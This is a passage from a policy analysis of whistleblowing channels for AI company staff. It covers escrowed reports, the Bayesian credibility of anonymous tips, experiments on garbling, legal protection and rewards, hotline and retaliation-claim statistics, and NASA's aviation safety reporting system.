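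The intermediary also has to decide what counts as a match. Two employees might accuse the same manager, one of falsifying a test and the other of filing paperwork late. Forwarding both allegations would leave the first employee almost as exposed as a lone accuser. Ayres and Unkovic also imagine seven allegations against seven different professors in one mathematics department. None of them match, but together they suggest a problem in the department. Ayres and Unkovic tentatively decide against a separate trigger for such patterns because it would make the system harder to explain.

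A professional body might still want an escrow. If evaluators at three AI companies each report that someone recorded an unfinished test as complete, no company has two reports against it, but the companies may share a badly designed form or a vague standard. The professional body could investigate that pattern without telling anyone which companies were involved, so this use of escrow would suit a learning channel well.

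Escrow can be unfair to the accused, who may have to recall events from years ago to answer a detailed account written at the time. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting people who expect an accusation deposit their own account. They also worry that authorities might take single complaints less seriously once matched ones became common, and that someone might deposit a false allegation to find out whether other allegations exist. Software that holds and matches the deposits doesn't solve these problems. A match also doesn't make reporters anonymous, and a company that learns that two of five people reported the same test can identify them more easily than before.

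### How much to believe a report

The people who run a reporting scheme often cannot check an anonymous report before deciding whether to act on it. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that the report is true depends on how common violations are and how much more likely people are to report a violation when one has occurred than when none has.

Suppose 5% of teams break a standard. A given member has a 40% chance of reporting a violation if the team has broken the standard, and a 4% chance of reporting one, through malice or an honest mistake, if it has not. Among 1,000 teams, counting one such member in each, the 50 that break the standard produce 20 reports and the other 950 produce 38. Only 20 of the 58 reports are true, so one report implies a 34% chance of a violation. That is far too low to justify a penalty, but it is almost seven times the original 5% and would easily justify asking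 questions.

A second report is strong further evidence of a violation if it is independent, meaning that the first report doesn't change the chance of a second once we know whether the violation is real. Before any reports, the odds of a violation are 1 to 19. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 10, because people are ten times as likely to report a real violation as an imaginary one. Two reports therefore raise the odds to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84%.

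Copied rumours break the independence assumption. If the second person only repeats what the first one said, the second report adds no information and the chance of a violation stays at 34%. If there is instead a 50% chance that the second person repeats the rumour whether or not it is true, and they otherwise report independently, the second report raises the chance of a violation to 41%, less than half the figure for independent reports.

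| What the scheme receives | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| Nothing, from a member who could have reported | 3% |
| One report | 34% |
| Two reports, the second copied from the first | 34% |
| Two reports, with a 50% chance that the second person repeats a rumour | 41% |
| Two independent reports | 84% |

Reports can be dependent even if the reporters have never talked to each other. Two evaluators may read the same faulty log and honestly reach the same wrong conclusion. The people running a scheme should therefore ask reporters how they got their information, although the answer may help to identify them. An escrow prevents people from copying a deposit they cannot see, but it can't stop two colleagues from discussing what they will report. Two anonymous reports may even come from the same person.

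Fear makes the reports that are still made less credible. If threats cut the probability of reporting a real violation from 40% to 10% but did not affect false reports, one report would imply only a 12% chance of a violation. Protecting reporters could therefore increase both the number and credibility of reports, as long as it did not increase false reports to the same extent.

These calculations treat the probability of reporting as fixed, but people may change their behaviour once they know how a scheme counts reports. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a potential abuser who faces several potential victims. When the punishment is large compared with the benefit of the crime, an abuser who has already harmed one person has more reason to leave the others alone. A victim then has more reason to doubt that anyone else will come forward, and each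 person wants to accuse only if others do. Accusations in the model can become almost uninformative, and crime becomes common. One remedy is to reduce the punishment.

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds a similar problem when a court adds up accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one unspecified offence and punishes it severely. This finding is a difficulty for schemes that wait for several reports before acting, an approach the Bayesian arithmetic seems to support. The problem should be smaller in a learning channel, because it does not punish anyone. A scheme could also respond to a single report by questioning the company, and save stronger action for cases where it finds other evidence.

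### Missing numbers

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI teams break safety standards, how often staff report it, or how often their reports are false, and the results are sensitive to all three. If 1% of teams broke a standard instead of 5%, one report would imply a 9% chance of a violation and two independent reports only 50%. The operators of a scheme could learn its rate of false reports by checking the ones they receive. To find out how many violations go unreported, they would need another source, such as random audits or a garbled survey.

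People may also behave differently from what the models predict. The evaluator may not understand a policy of random investigations, or may not believe that the regulator follows it. An angry manager may punish a suspected reporter even when a calculating one would not.

Colleagues' reactions matter too. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models Britain's public health service as a game in which colleagues see a report and decide whether to support the whistleblower, defect or try to "eliminate" them. They know only roughly how serious the problem is, and the whistleblower may be genuine or vexatious. At an AI company, colleagues may own shares that would lose value if a safety report delayed a release. An evaluator might fear their reaction as much as the manager's, and a random audit policy would do little to reduce that fear.

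## Experiments on anonymity, protection and rewards

Researchers can offer one group a safer way to report and another the usual way, then compare how many people speak up. These comparisons include people who stay silent, who are missing from the known cases. Most experiments use students who play for a few dollars, but the main trial of garbling took place among factory workers who had reason to fear their actual supervisors.

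### Garbled answers in two clothing factories

For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer that employs more than 25,000 people. Interviewers from an outside research institute telephoned 2,245 workers at two of its plants. They asked each worker three yes-or-no questions about whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

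The researchers varied three features of the call at random:

- **Garbling.** A computer turned 20% of noes into yeses, and the interviewer explained this beforehand.
- **Rapport.** The interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies.
- **Less identifying detail.** The interviewer did not ask for the worker's production team or supervisor.

Garbling had by far the clearest effect. The increases below exclude the false yeses that the computer added.

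| Type of harassment | Workers who said yes to an ordinary question | Increase from garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harm | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

Neither building rapport nor leaving out the worker's team clearly raised reporting. Omitting the team may have added about three points for physical harm, but the estimate is imprecise. This is discouraging for schemes that would protect people only by recording less about them. However, even the most protected answers were confidential rather than anonymous, because the interviewers had called each worker on a number from the company's personnel department.

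Warner did not settle whether people would answer honestly when a spinner protected them. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that many do not, because people instructed by the device to give the embarrassing answer often give the safe one instead. They used a computer to prevent this. The interviewers also told the garbling group that the system made it safe to report, and this reassurance alone might have changed some answers. However, all the groups answered a separate placebo question similarly. Nobody had an independent record of the harassment, so the trial cannot prove that the additional yeses were true.

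The trial also improved on the simple garbling described earlier, in which an evaluator on a five-person team had a 41% chance of being the only recorded yes. The researchers chose in advance which two of every ten consecutive answers the computer would record as yes. If a professional body fixed one false yes in each team of five, the evaluator's chance would fall to 20%. Fixing the number also makes the results more precise, and in the earlier example of 300 AI staff it would reduce the standard error from about 3.2 points to 1.9. However, a manager who knew the rule and saw two yeses from one team would know that at least one was real. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that this version protects people less if the data leak.

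In these results, teams with at least one reported victim had a 17% chance of a second for threats, 14% for physical harm and 8% for sexual harassment. An information escrow that waited for two matching reports would therefore have released very few of them. AI safety violations may be different, since several people can witness the same unfinished test, but each witness still has to decide to report it.

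The company received totals but no names. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the researchers advised the company's managers that dismissing every offender would be very costly because so many teams were affected, and that changing supervisors' behaviour and company norms might cost less.

### Adding an anonymous channel

An anonymous channel may attract people who would otherwise have given their names. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to have an anonymous channel for concerns about accounting. Kaplan and Schultz, in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, examined whether such a channel could make the whole reporting system less effective. They found that having one made people less likely to say they would use the channels that required a name.

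Replacing named reports with anonymous ones is a drawback if named reports are easier to investigate. The number of anonymous reports a new scheme receives will overstate its benefit unless someone also checks whether named reports have fallen. But participants in this kind of experiment say what they would do in an imaginary case, where giving a name carries no risk. An evaluator who could lose their job might never have made a named report, so these experiments may overstate how many named reports an anonymous channel replaces.

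An outside operator may make anonymity more believable. *Whistleblowing Intentions of Lower-Level Employees* (Gao, Greenberg and Wong-On-Wing, 2015) starts from the suggestion that a channel run by a third party protects anonymity better and looks more proper. The Bangladeshi trial cannot separate this effect from the others, because outside interviewers made every call.

### Legal protection and false reports

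Companies' fear that protection encourages false reports has some experimental support. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) ran a laboratory game with 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, an employer could earn extra money by harming a third party. An employee decided whether to ask a prosecutor to investigate if the employer had done this, and whether to ask if the employer had not. An investigation always revealed the truth. The employer could then dismiss the employee.

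Half of the employees were less productive than a replacement would be, so the employer gained by dismissing them. The other half were more productive, so their jobs were fairly secure. The main comparison, with 240 participants, was between a game without protection and one in which the employer could not dismiss anyone who had reported.

| Outcome | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
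|---|---|---|
| Secure employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Secure employees who reported misconduct that had not happened | 14% | 38% |
| Insecure employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Insecure employees who reported misconduct that had not happened | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that led to an investigation | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that nobody detected | 29% | 38% |

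Protection made employees more willing to report real misconduct, but prosecutors caught less of it because they ignored more reports. If prosecutors had kept investigating 93% of reports, only about 13% of the misconduct would have gone undetected.

The prosecutors had reason to ignore some of these reports, because the game's payoffs made an investigation worthwhile only if a report had at least a two-thirds chance of being true. The earlier Bayesian example assumed that people are ten times as likely to report a real violation as an imaginary one. With protection, that ratio in Hamburg was only 2.3 for secure employees and 1.2 for insecure employees, so a report from an insecure employee was almost no evidence of a violation.

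In another version, employees got protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. False reports fell to 19% among insecure employees and 5% among secure ones, while most employees still reported real misconduct. The share of reports that were true rose to 76%, higher than in the game without protection. Prosecutors nevertheless investigated only 79% of reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues suspect that prosecutors underestimate how informative reports are once protection exists. If so, the people who receive reports under any scheme might distrust them even when most are true.

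This stricter rule would be a poor model for AI law. The game revealed the truth immediately, but Mechtenberg and colleagues note that real whistleblowers may wait years for a court to confirm what they reported. An evaluator who had to be right to keep their job might reasonably stay silent about an unfinished test. The laws that cover AI employees require only a reasonable belief, which is closer to the version of the rule that produced many false reports.

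Anonymity does not create the same incentive to lie, because someone who stays anonymous cannot use a report to avoid dismissal. The Hamburg employees gained from false reports because the employer knew who had reported and could not dismiss them. Anonymous reporters might still lie out of malice, with less risk of getting caught, but this experiment did not test that.

### How investigators judge anonymous reports

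Investigators appear to discount anonymous reports when they cannot reply to the sender. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2021) describes an online experiment in which investigators evaluated simulated exchanges with a whistleblower. They found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than named ones when communication went only one way, but there was no statistically significant difference when the two sides could exchange messages.

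That result does not prove that investigators trusted the two groups equally, since the study could have missed a small difference. It is still a good reason to provide a secure inbox, which would let an investigator question the evaluator and judge the answers instead of the missing name. But each answer may narrow the set of people who could have sent the report, and a detailed reply about the test log might narrow it from five people to one.

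### Rewards, duties and public judgement

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) studied whether money and public opinion affect whistleblowing by people who benefit from their employer's misconduct, as AI employees with shares might. The study recruited 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some formed firms of one manager and two employees and did team-building tasks to create loyalty. The manager could then break the law to double the firm's shared fund. Doing so cost each of six people who played the public $1.

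Employees stated in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost them $2.50, but in some sessions it also earned a $5 reward. In some sessions the public could send whistleblowers a smiling, frowning or neutral face, and in some the public knew that it lost money when a manager broke the law. The table shows the share of employees willing to report.

| | No reward, no public judgement | Reward only | Public judgement only | Both |
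|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

Rewards made a large difference in three of the four comparisons. They had no effect when the public knew about the harm but could not judge the whistleblower, and Butler and colleagues can only speculate about why. Each figure is based on about 26 employees, so a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. Only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law, too few to show whether rewards deterred lawbreaking.

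Public judgement seems to discourage reporting when the public cannot see the harm. It reduced willingness to report by about 15 points across the sessions where the harm was hidden. The unfinished test resembles those sessions, because nobody outside the company has noticed any damage and some people may see the evaluator as disloyal. Keeping the evaluator's name from the public could therefore help even if the company never retaliated. Publicity may better suit someone like Coxon, who warned of a danger that many people already feared.

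Rewards can also backfire. Fiorin's *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* describes a field experiment in which employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education reported confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Some employees saw examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face. Fiorin concludes that an aversion to being paid for harming others can reverse the effect of a reward. An AI evaluator might feel the same aversion to being paid for reporting a colleague who signed a false test record. This is a reason for caution about proposals to pay whistleblowers part of a company's fine, such as the one before the New York City Council. However, a fine on the company may trouble people less than a penalty for a colleague.

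Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that "prosocial" rewards, which benefit others rather than the reporter, also made people more likely to report, and motivated them no less than cash did.

Making reporting a duty may be a cheaper option for a professional body. In a laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that a simple command to report misconduct made people more likely to do so, as did rewards. Fines for staying silent had the strongest effect. The body could put the command in its code of conduct and discipline members who ignored it. But a member who reported anonymously could not easily prove that they had complied, so an enforced duty would work better with confidential reports.

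### From these participants to AI engineers

In the Hamburg laboratory experiment, a dismissed employee lost a wage worth about €2.70, and only if the computer later selected that round for payment, whereas Kokotajlo risked shares worth nearly $2 million. AI engineers probably have more to gain from an untraceable channel than the students did, but they may demand stronger proof that it works. In Bangladesh, Boudreau and colleagues chose a 20% rate of false yeses partly because workers in focus groups felt it protected them. People with millions of dollars at risk might want a higher rate, which would make the results less precise.

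Evidence from actual fraud cases suggests that rewards, at least, also have an effect when the stakes are large. Butler and colleagues cite an analysis by Dyck, Morse and Zingales of fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of cases in sectors where a federal law offered them a share of the money recovered, and 14% elsewhere. The sectors may differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

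Owning shares in their company also gives AI employees a reason to keep quiet. Schmolke and Utikal found that people harmed by misconduct were more likely to report it than people who were unaffected or had profited. The Bangladeshi workers were reporting harm to themselves, whereas an evaluator at an AI company may own stock that rises when a model is released on time. The size of the garbling effect in Bangladesh is therefore a poor predictor of its size at an AI company, even though those workers had more to fear than the students.

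The small size of the AI industry could reduce both true and false reports. Students in the Hamburg experiment met new partners in every round, so they had no reputation to protect. An engineer who invented a violation might struggle to find another job, which is why Mechtenberg and colleagues expect false reports to be rarer outside the laboratory. An engineer who reported a real violation under their own name could also be blacklisted.

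Employees in the Hamburg game also knew exactly what their employer had done, so every false report was deliberate. At an AI company, an evaluator may misread a log or a vaguely worded framework and mistakenly report a violation. Legal protection might increase these mistaken reports as well as lies, but the experiment provides little evidence of how many to expect.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with staff at the leading AI companies. A professional body could do so by asking some of its members directly about unfinished tests and others through a garbled survey. The experiment would need a large sample. If 5.5% said yes when asked directly and 10% truthfully said yes under garbling, an increase similar to those in Bangladesh, a trial with 300 people in each group and a fixed number of false yeses would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

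## Company hotline records and retaliation claims

Hotline and court records come from people who could lose their jobs, unlike the students in most experiments. Companies log millions of internal reports a year, and the US Labor Department publishes the outcomes of thousands of retaliation complaints. But nobody was randomly assigned to different conditions, so most of the figures have more than one possible explanation.

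### What a rise in reports means

The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems its staff see and what share they report. If staff see 40 problems and report a tenth, the company receives four reports. It also receives four if they see eight and report half. A rise in reports could therefore mean more wrongdoing or more trust.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined whether heavy internal reporting is mainly a sign of wrongdoing by comparing reports with companies' legal troubles. They analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, over a period that the FCPA Compliance Report puts at about 15 years. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. If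 heavy reporting were mainly a sign of wrongdoing, these companies should have had more of both. They also had fewer whistleblowers going to outside regulators.

In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch conclude that a high number of reports indicates that management is trying to address problems early. That is plausible, but a well-run company might encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. If so, a badly run company would gain little by copying its hotline.

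Lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety because people can only sue over problems they know about, and people outside the company may not know that an evaluator left a test unfinished. An AI company could have no hotline reports and no lawsuits against it while its staff regularly cut tests short.

### Anonymous reports in the benchmark data

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* has the largest set of current figures, covering 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an interest in showing that they work. NAVEX also supplied the data for Stubben and Welch's study, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The benchmark leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year, which probably removes many of the hotlines that staff distrust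 most.

At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, gives 56% for its own cases. However, NAVEX's median gives small and large organisations equal weight, and large ones tend to have lower rates of anonymity. NAVEX's figures for individual types of report imply that only about 28% of all the reports were anonymous.

The median substantiation rate was 34% for anonymous reports and 50% for named ones. A report counts as substantiated if the organisation's own investigation found it at least partly correct. NAVEX excludes cases that closed for lack of information from these rates. Anonymous reports probably end that way more often, so the true gap may be wider.

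The gap does not prove that anonymous people are less truthful, because an investigator who cannot ask questions may fail to confirm a true report. Only 31% of anonymous reporters ever returned to the system to follow up. The method of reporting also matters:

| How the report arrived | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Web form | 71% | 39% |
| Other, mostly in person | 3% | 60% |

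Web reports were more often anonymous than telephone reports, yet organisations substantiated more of them. If anonymity itself made reports unreliable, the web figure should have been lower. People who report in person may have clearer evidence, or problems that are easier to check.

Most of these reports have little in common with the evaluator's. Workplace conduct, such as harassment and incivility, accounted for 48% of the total. Product quality and safety, perhaps the closest category to violations of an AI safety standard, accounted for 0.7%. Of the product safety reports, only 18% were anonymous, and organisations substantiated 69%. That substantiation rate is an encouraging sign of the quality of technical reports, but it comes from industries such as manufacturing and health care, where a fault may be easier to confirm than a shortcut in an AI test.

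Comparisons between companies also depend on which reports each company counts. Organisations that logged reports from every source, including conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that logged only web and telephone reports. An AI company that published its number of reports without saying which sources it included would tell outsiders very little.

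### Whether anyone answers

A company's hotline may not work. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested this by contacting companies' hotlines with four inquiries about alleged misconduct. An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, gives the number of companies as nearly 250. About a fifth had obstacles such as a disconnected telephone line or an email address that bounced messages, according to the economics website ProMarket.

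This method avoids the problem of interpreting report counts. Soltes sent the inquiries himself, so a company's failure to receive one could not reflect how much misconduct its staff had seen or how much they trusted it. The test provides less evidence about what happens after a company answers. A professional body could run a similar check on AI companies' channels at little cost and without confidential information.

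### How retaliation claims end

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, is a useful guide to how California's SB 53 might work. Both laws set the same burden of proof, including the "clear and convincing" standard for employers. Scholars praised Sarbanes-Oxley as one of the most protective whistleblower laws in the world, but few employees who brought claims under it won.

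Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* examined more than 700 decisions, covering every Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation case the Labor Department resolved in roughly the law's first three years. Employees complain first to the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it decided (3.6%), and the judges did so in six of 93 (6.5%).

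Later results were no better. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) obtained OSHA data showing that the agency upheld 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211 from 2002 to May 2011. In 2010 Congress doubled the deadline for filing a complaint to 180 days and made clear that the law covers subsidiaries of listed companies. Yet OSHA upheld only nine of the 803 complaints it resolved between fiscal years 2018 and 2023.

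| Outcome at OSHA | Complaints filed 2002–2005 (491) | Complaints resolved 2018–2023 (803) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding for the employee | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Settlement | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| Finding for the employer, or dismissal | 70.9% | 58.0% |
| Withdrawn or moved to federal court | 14.7% | 21.4% |

The share of employees who got either a favourable finding or a settlement rose from 14% to 21%, so looking only at findings makes the law seem less useful than it is. But some settlements may be small payments to avoid legal costs. Moberly asked the department how much employers had paid but had not received the figures when he published.

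These figures also do not show how many complaints were justified, because settlements may remove the strongest cases before a decision and withdrawals may remove the weakest. The organisations in NAVEX's data substantiated only 16% of internal complaints about retaliation, but this is not a good check either because they were judging their own conduct.

### Why so few employees won

Most of the employees in Moberly's study lost before anyone decided why the employer had punished them. Judges relied on a legal or procedural ground in 95% of the cases employers won. In about a third, the employee had missed the deadline, which was then 90 days. One employer had agreed not to invoke the deadline while the two sides discussed a settlement, but the judge still dismissed the claim as late.

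Other employees' claims failed because they had reported the wrong kind of misconduct. In *Grant v. Dominion East Ohio Gas*, the judge accepted that an employee had properly reported accounting irregularities, but denied protection because the employee had not tied them to fraud against shareholders. An evaluator who relies on SB 53's danger ground could similarly be denied protection.

The generous burden of proof made less difference than Congress presumably intended. OSHA decided 121 cases in which the only remaining question was whether the report had led to the punishment, and employees won 13 of them (10.7%). Judges decided nine such cases, and employees won five. In 37 of OSHA's cases, the employer had to meet the "clear and convincing" standard, and OSHA sided with the employer in 24.

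Moberly suspects that OSHA often applied the wrong standard. Its general manual for investigators used examples from an older law with a lower burden for employers, and the agency received no extra money to hire people who understood securities law. Nine cases are too few to show how much better the judges were, but the contrast suggests that employees at AI companies need both a well-drafted law and decision-makers who understand the burden of proof and the technology.

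SB 53 may have an advantage here because an employee can sue in court without going through OSHA. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would send employees to the Labor Department first. Moberly cites a study of California trials in 1998 and 1999 in which whistleblowers who sued for wrongful dismissal won 63% of the time, though that figure leaves out weaker claims that never reached trial.

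### The speed of a remedy

OSHA's rules allowed 60 days for a Sarbanes-Oxley investigation, but investigations averaged 127 days in fiscal year 2005. By early 2020, the average retaliation investigation under all the laws OSHA enforces took 279 days, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. Appeals add more time. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that judges took about nine months on average in 2007, and that the final stage of review took from 30 days to more than five years.

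The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021) audited the OSHA region that includes California and found that 88% of sampled cases had missed their legal deadline, by an average of 634 days. Delays were probably worse there than elsewhere, because investigators had about twice the national caseload. Many AI companies have their headquarters in this region.

OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that represents employers. New complaints rose slightly over the same period, from 3,243 to 3,352, so the number per employee rose from about 22 to 29.

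The White House budget for 2027 proposes moving most of OSHA's whistleblower work to an Office of Civil Rights. Complaints under the workplace safety law would stay with OSHA, while those under Sarbanes-Oxley and other laws would move, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns*. The new office would start with 38 of the 114 staff. If Congress passed the federal AI bill, an understaffed office might have to handle a new and highly technical subject.

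An evaluator who waited 279 days for a first decision might find the company had already replaced the model. Reinstatement would also be less attractive if the team had reorganised or the evaluator had taken another job. Temporary relief, which SB 53 allows a court to order while a case continues, could therefore help the evaluator more than a larger award at the end. Sarbanes-Oxley lets OSHA order immediate reinstatement, but only after finding for the employee.

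### Income and equity during a dispute

People seem more willing to report when losing their job would cost them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in US unemployment benefits. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, judging by measures such as poor employee relations and weak internal controls.

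The rise in complaints does not appear to reflect more wrongdoing. A change in benefits comes from outside the company, and an earlier version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, tested for an increase in underlying misconduct and ruled it out. It also estimated that a law that fully protected whistleblowers' jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No real law does that, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on what job protection could achieve for these workers.

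The additional complaints also led to more violations and penalties, so at least some of them had merit. Unemployment benefits do not depend on having reported anything, unlike the protection in the Hamburg laboratory experiment. Paying people's living costs after they are dismissed might therefore encourage honest reports without giving poor performers the same reason to make false ones.

The effect may be much larger or smaller for AI engineers. Unemployment benefits would replace only a small part of most engineers' salaries, but many engineers also have savings and could find another job, unless the industry blacklisted them. A professional body could offer loans or grants tied to the length of the dispute. It would need to know who the recipients were, so this support would suit people who had already been identified.

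Equity is harder to protect. Employees usually receive shares in instalments, and someone whose shares arrive every three months would miss three instalments during a 279-day investigation. Stock options can also expire within a few months after an employee leaves. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, only an employee who wins is entitled to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", which might cover these losses. For someone with as much equity at stake as Kokotajlo, back pay would be a small part of the remedy.

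A better rule for AI employees would let a court order the company, at the start of a dispute, to set aside the disputed shares and suspend any deadline for exercising options until the case ended. The company would lose little if it won, and the employee would have less reason to accept a poor settlement.

### Rewards and weak tips

The SEC, the US securities regulator, runs a reward programme for people who report breaches of securities law. Whistleblowers whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receive between 10% and 30% of the money, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) reports that the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025, down from $255 million the year before. The average was about $1.25 million per person. The awards related to 31 enforcement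 actions, according to Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026).

The SEC's whistleblower award programme has become less dependable. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided that quarter, after the lowest annual total since 2017. Total payments for the 2026 fiscal year were slightly up by August, but Wang (2026) found in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* that the average award had shrunk. The SEC also lost 17% of its staff in 2025. Because an award depends on the agency's budget and priorities years after the employee reports, someone deciding whether to risk their career cannot count on receiving one.

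Copying the SEC's award formula would not work well with current AI penalties. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a single fine would not exceed the SEC's threshold. Even without the threshold, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from it, far less than some AI employees stand to lose in shares. Many employees also do not know that whistleblower programmes exist, and others doubt the regulator will investigate (Heese and Leonelli, 2025, *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*).

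The usual objection to rewards is that they attract weak tips from people hoping for money, which waste investigators' time and harm innocent companies. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tested this using the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the US government and keep part of what it recovers. Some appeals-court decisions had increased the financial incentive to sue. Because these rulings did not make companies more dishonest, a rise in lawsuits afterwards more likely meant that people had become more willing to report.

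The number of lawsuits rose, and so did the share that the government joined. If the larger rewards had mainly attracted weak cases, that share should have fallen. Government investigations also took longer, perhaps because the new cases were more substantial or because investigators had more work. Together with the earlier finding that employees exposed more fraud in industries where they could earn a reward, this is fairly good evidence that rewards can bring in useful information.

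False Claims Act suits are weaker evidence about a scheme that accepts tips through a web form, because an anonymous form does not filter out weak claims as a lawsuit does. Someone who sues under the Act has to prepare a legal case, usually with a lawyer who will not want to spend years on a hopeless claim. The fraud in these suits also has a measurable cost to the government, whereas an evaluator's unfinished test may have no victim and no obvious sum to share with the whistleblower.

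Rewards are also hard to combine with untraceable reports, because anyone claiming a reward eventually has to prove that they sent the tip. The SEC accepts anonymous tips if a lawyer submits them, but it must learn the tipster's identity before it pays. A similar arrangement could work for an AI enforcement channel. A channel meant for learning rather than enforcement would collect no fines to pay rewards from.

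## Confidential reporting schemes in aviation, rail and construction

Three learning channels have each collected reports for at least 20 years without paying for them. NASA runs one for American aviation. Two engineering institutions own CROSS, which covers British construction, and CIRAS is a hotline for workers in British rail and other transport. All three are confidential rather than anonymous. A few staff know who sent each report, and they delete the name when they no longer need it.

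### Why the US regulator chose NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

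The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started its own reporting programme in May 1975. NASA took over collecting the reports in April 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots have a reason not to tell the FAA about their mistakes, because it can fine them and suspend their certificates, but NASA has no such power.

The FAA still pays for the scheme. NASA's *Supporting Statement* argues that reports keep coming because people can send them to someone other than their employer or the regulator. NASA cannot punish anyone, and it keeps the pilot's name from the FAA, which could.

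### From a form to a public record

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff process a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker fills in a form, usually online. The top of the form, called the ID strip, carries the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts with long experience in aviation read the report within five working days.
3. If it describes a hazard, staff may send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can fix the problem.
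4. Staff combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to analyse in full. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a point.
5. They remove everything that could directly or indirectly identify the reporter, and send the ID strip back as proof that the person filed a report.
6. After a final check, the record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original.

NASA cannot order fixes, so it passes reports to organizations that can. In 2023, for example, it passed on a report about the charting of a holding pattern, where aircraft circle while they wait. An FAA office found that two charts showed different directions for the pattern and arranged a correction.

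NASA keeps the reporter's name and telephone number for a while so that analysts can ask questions. Once it has returned the ID strip and destroyed the original report, it has no name to leak or give to a court, but it also cannot ask the reporter anything else.

### Immunity and the 10-day deadline

The FAA regards a report to NASA as a sign of a constructive attitude. If it learns about the violation in some other way, it can still record a finding against the person. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if four conditions hold:

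- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation law in the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned ID strip provides that proof. NASA stamps it with the date the report arrived, so the pilot can show it to the FAA years later, even though NASA no longer has a record of who the pilot is. A professional body could issue similar receipts to members who need to claim a reward or show that they met a duty to report.

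The deadline probably also prompts people to file reports they would otherwise put off. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude may not know within 10 days whether anyone noticed, so the safe choice is to file.

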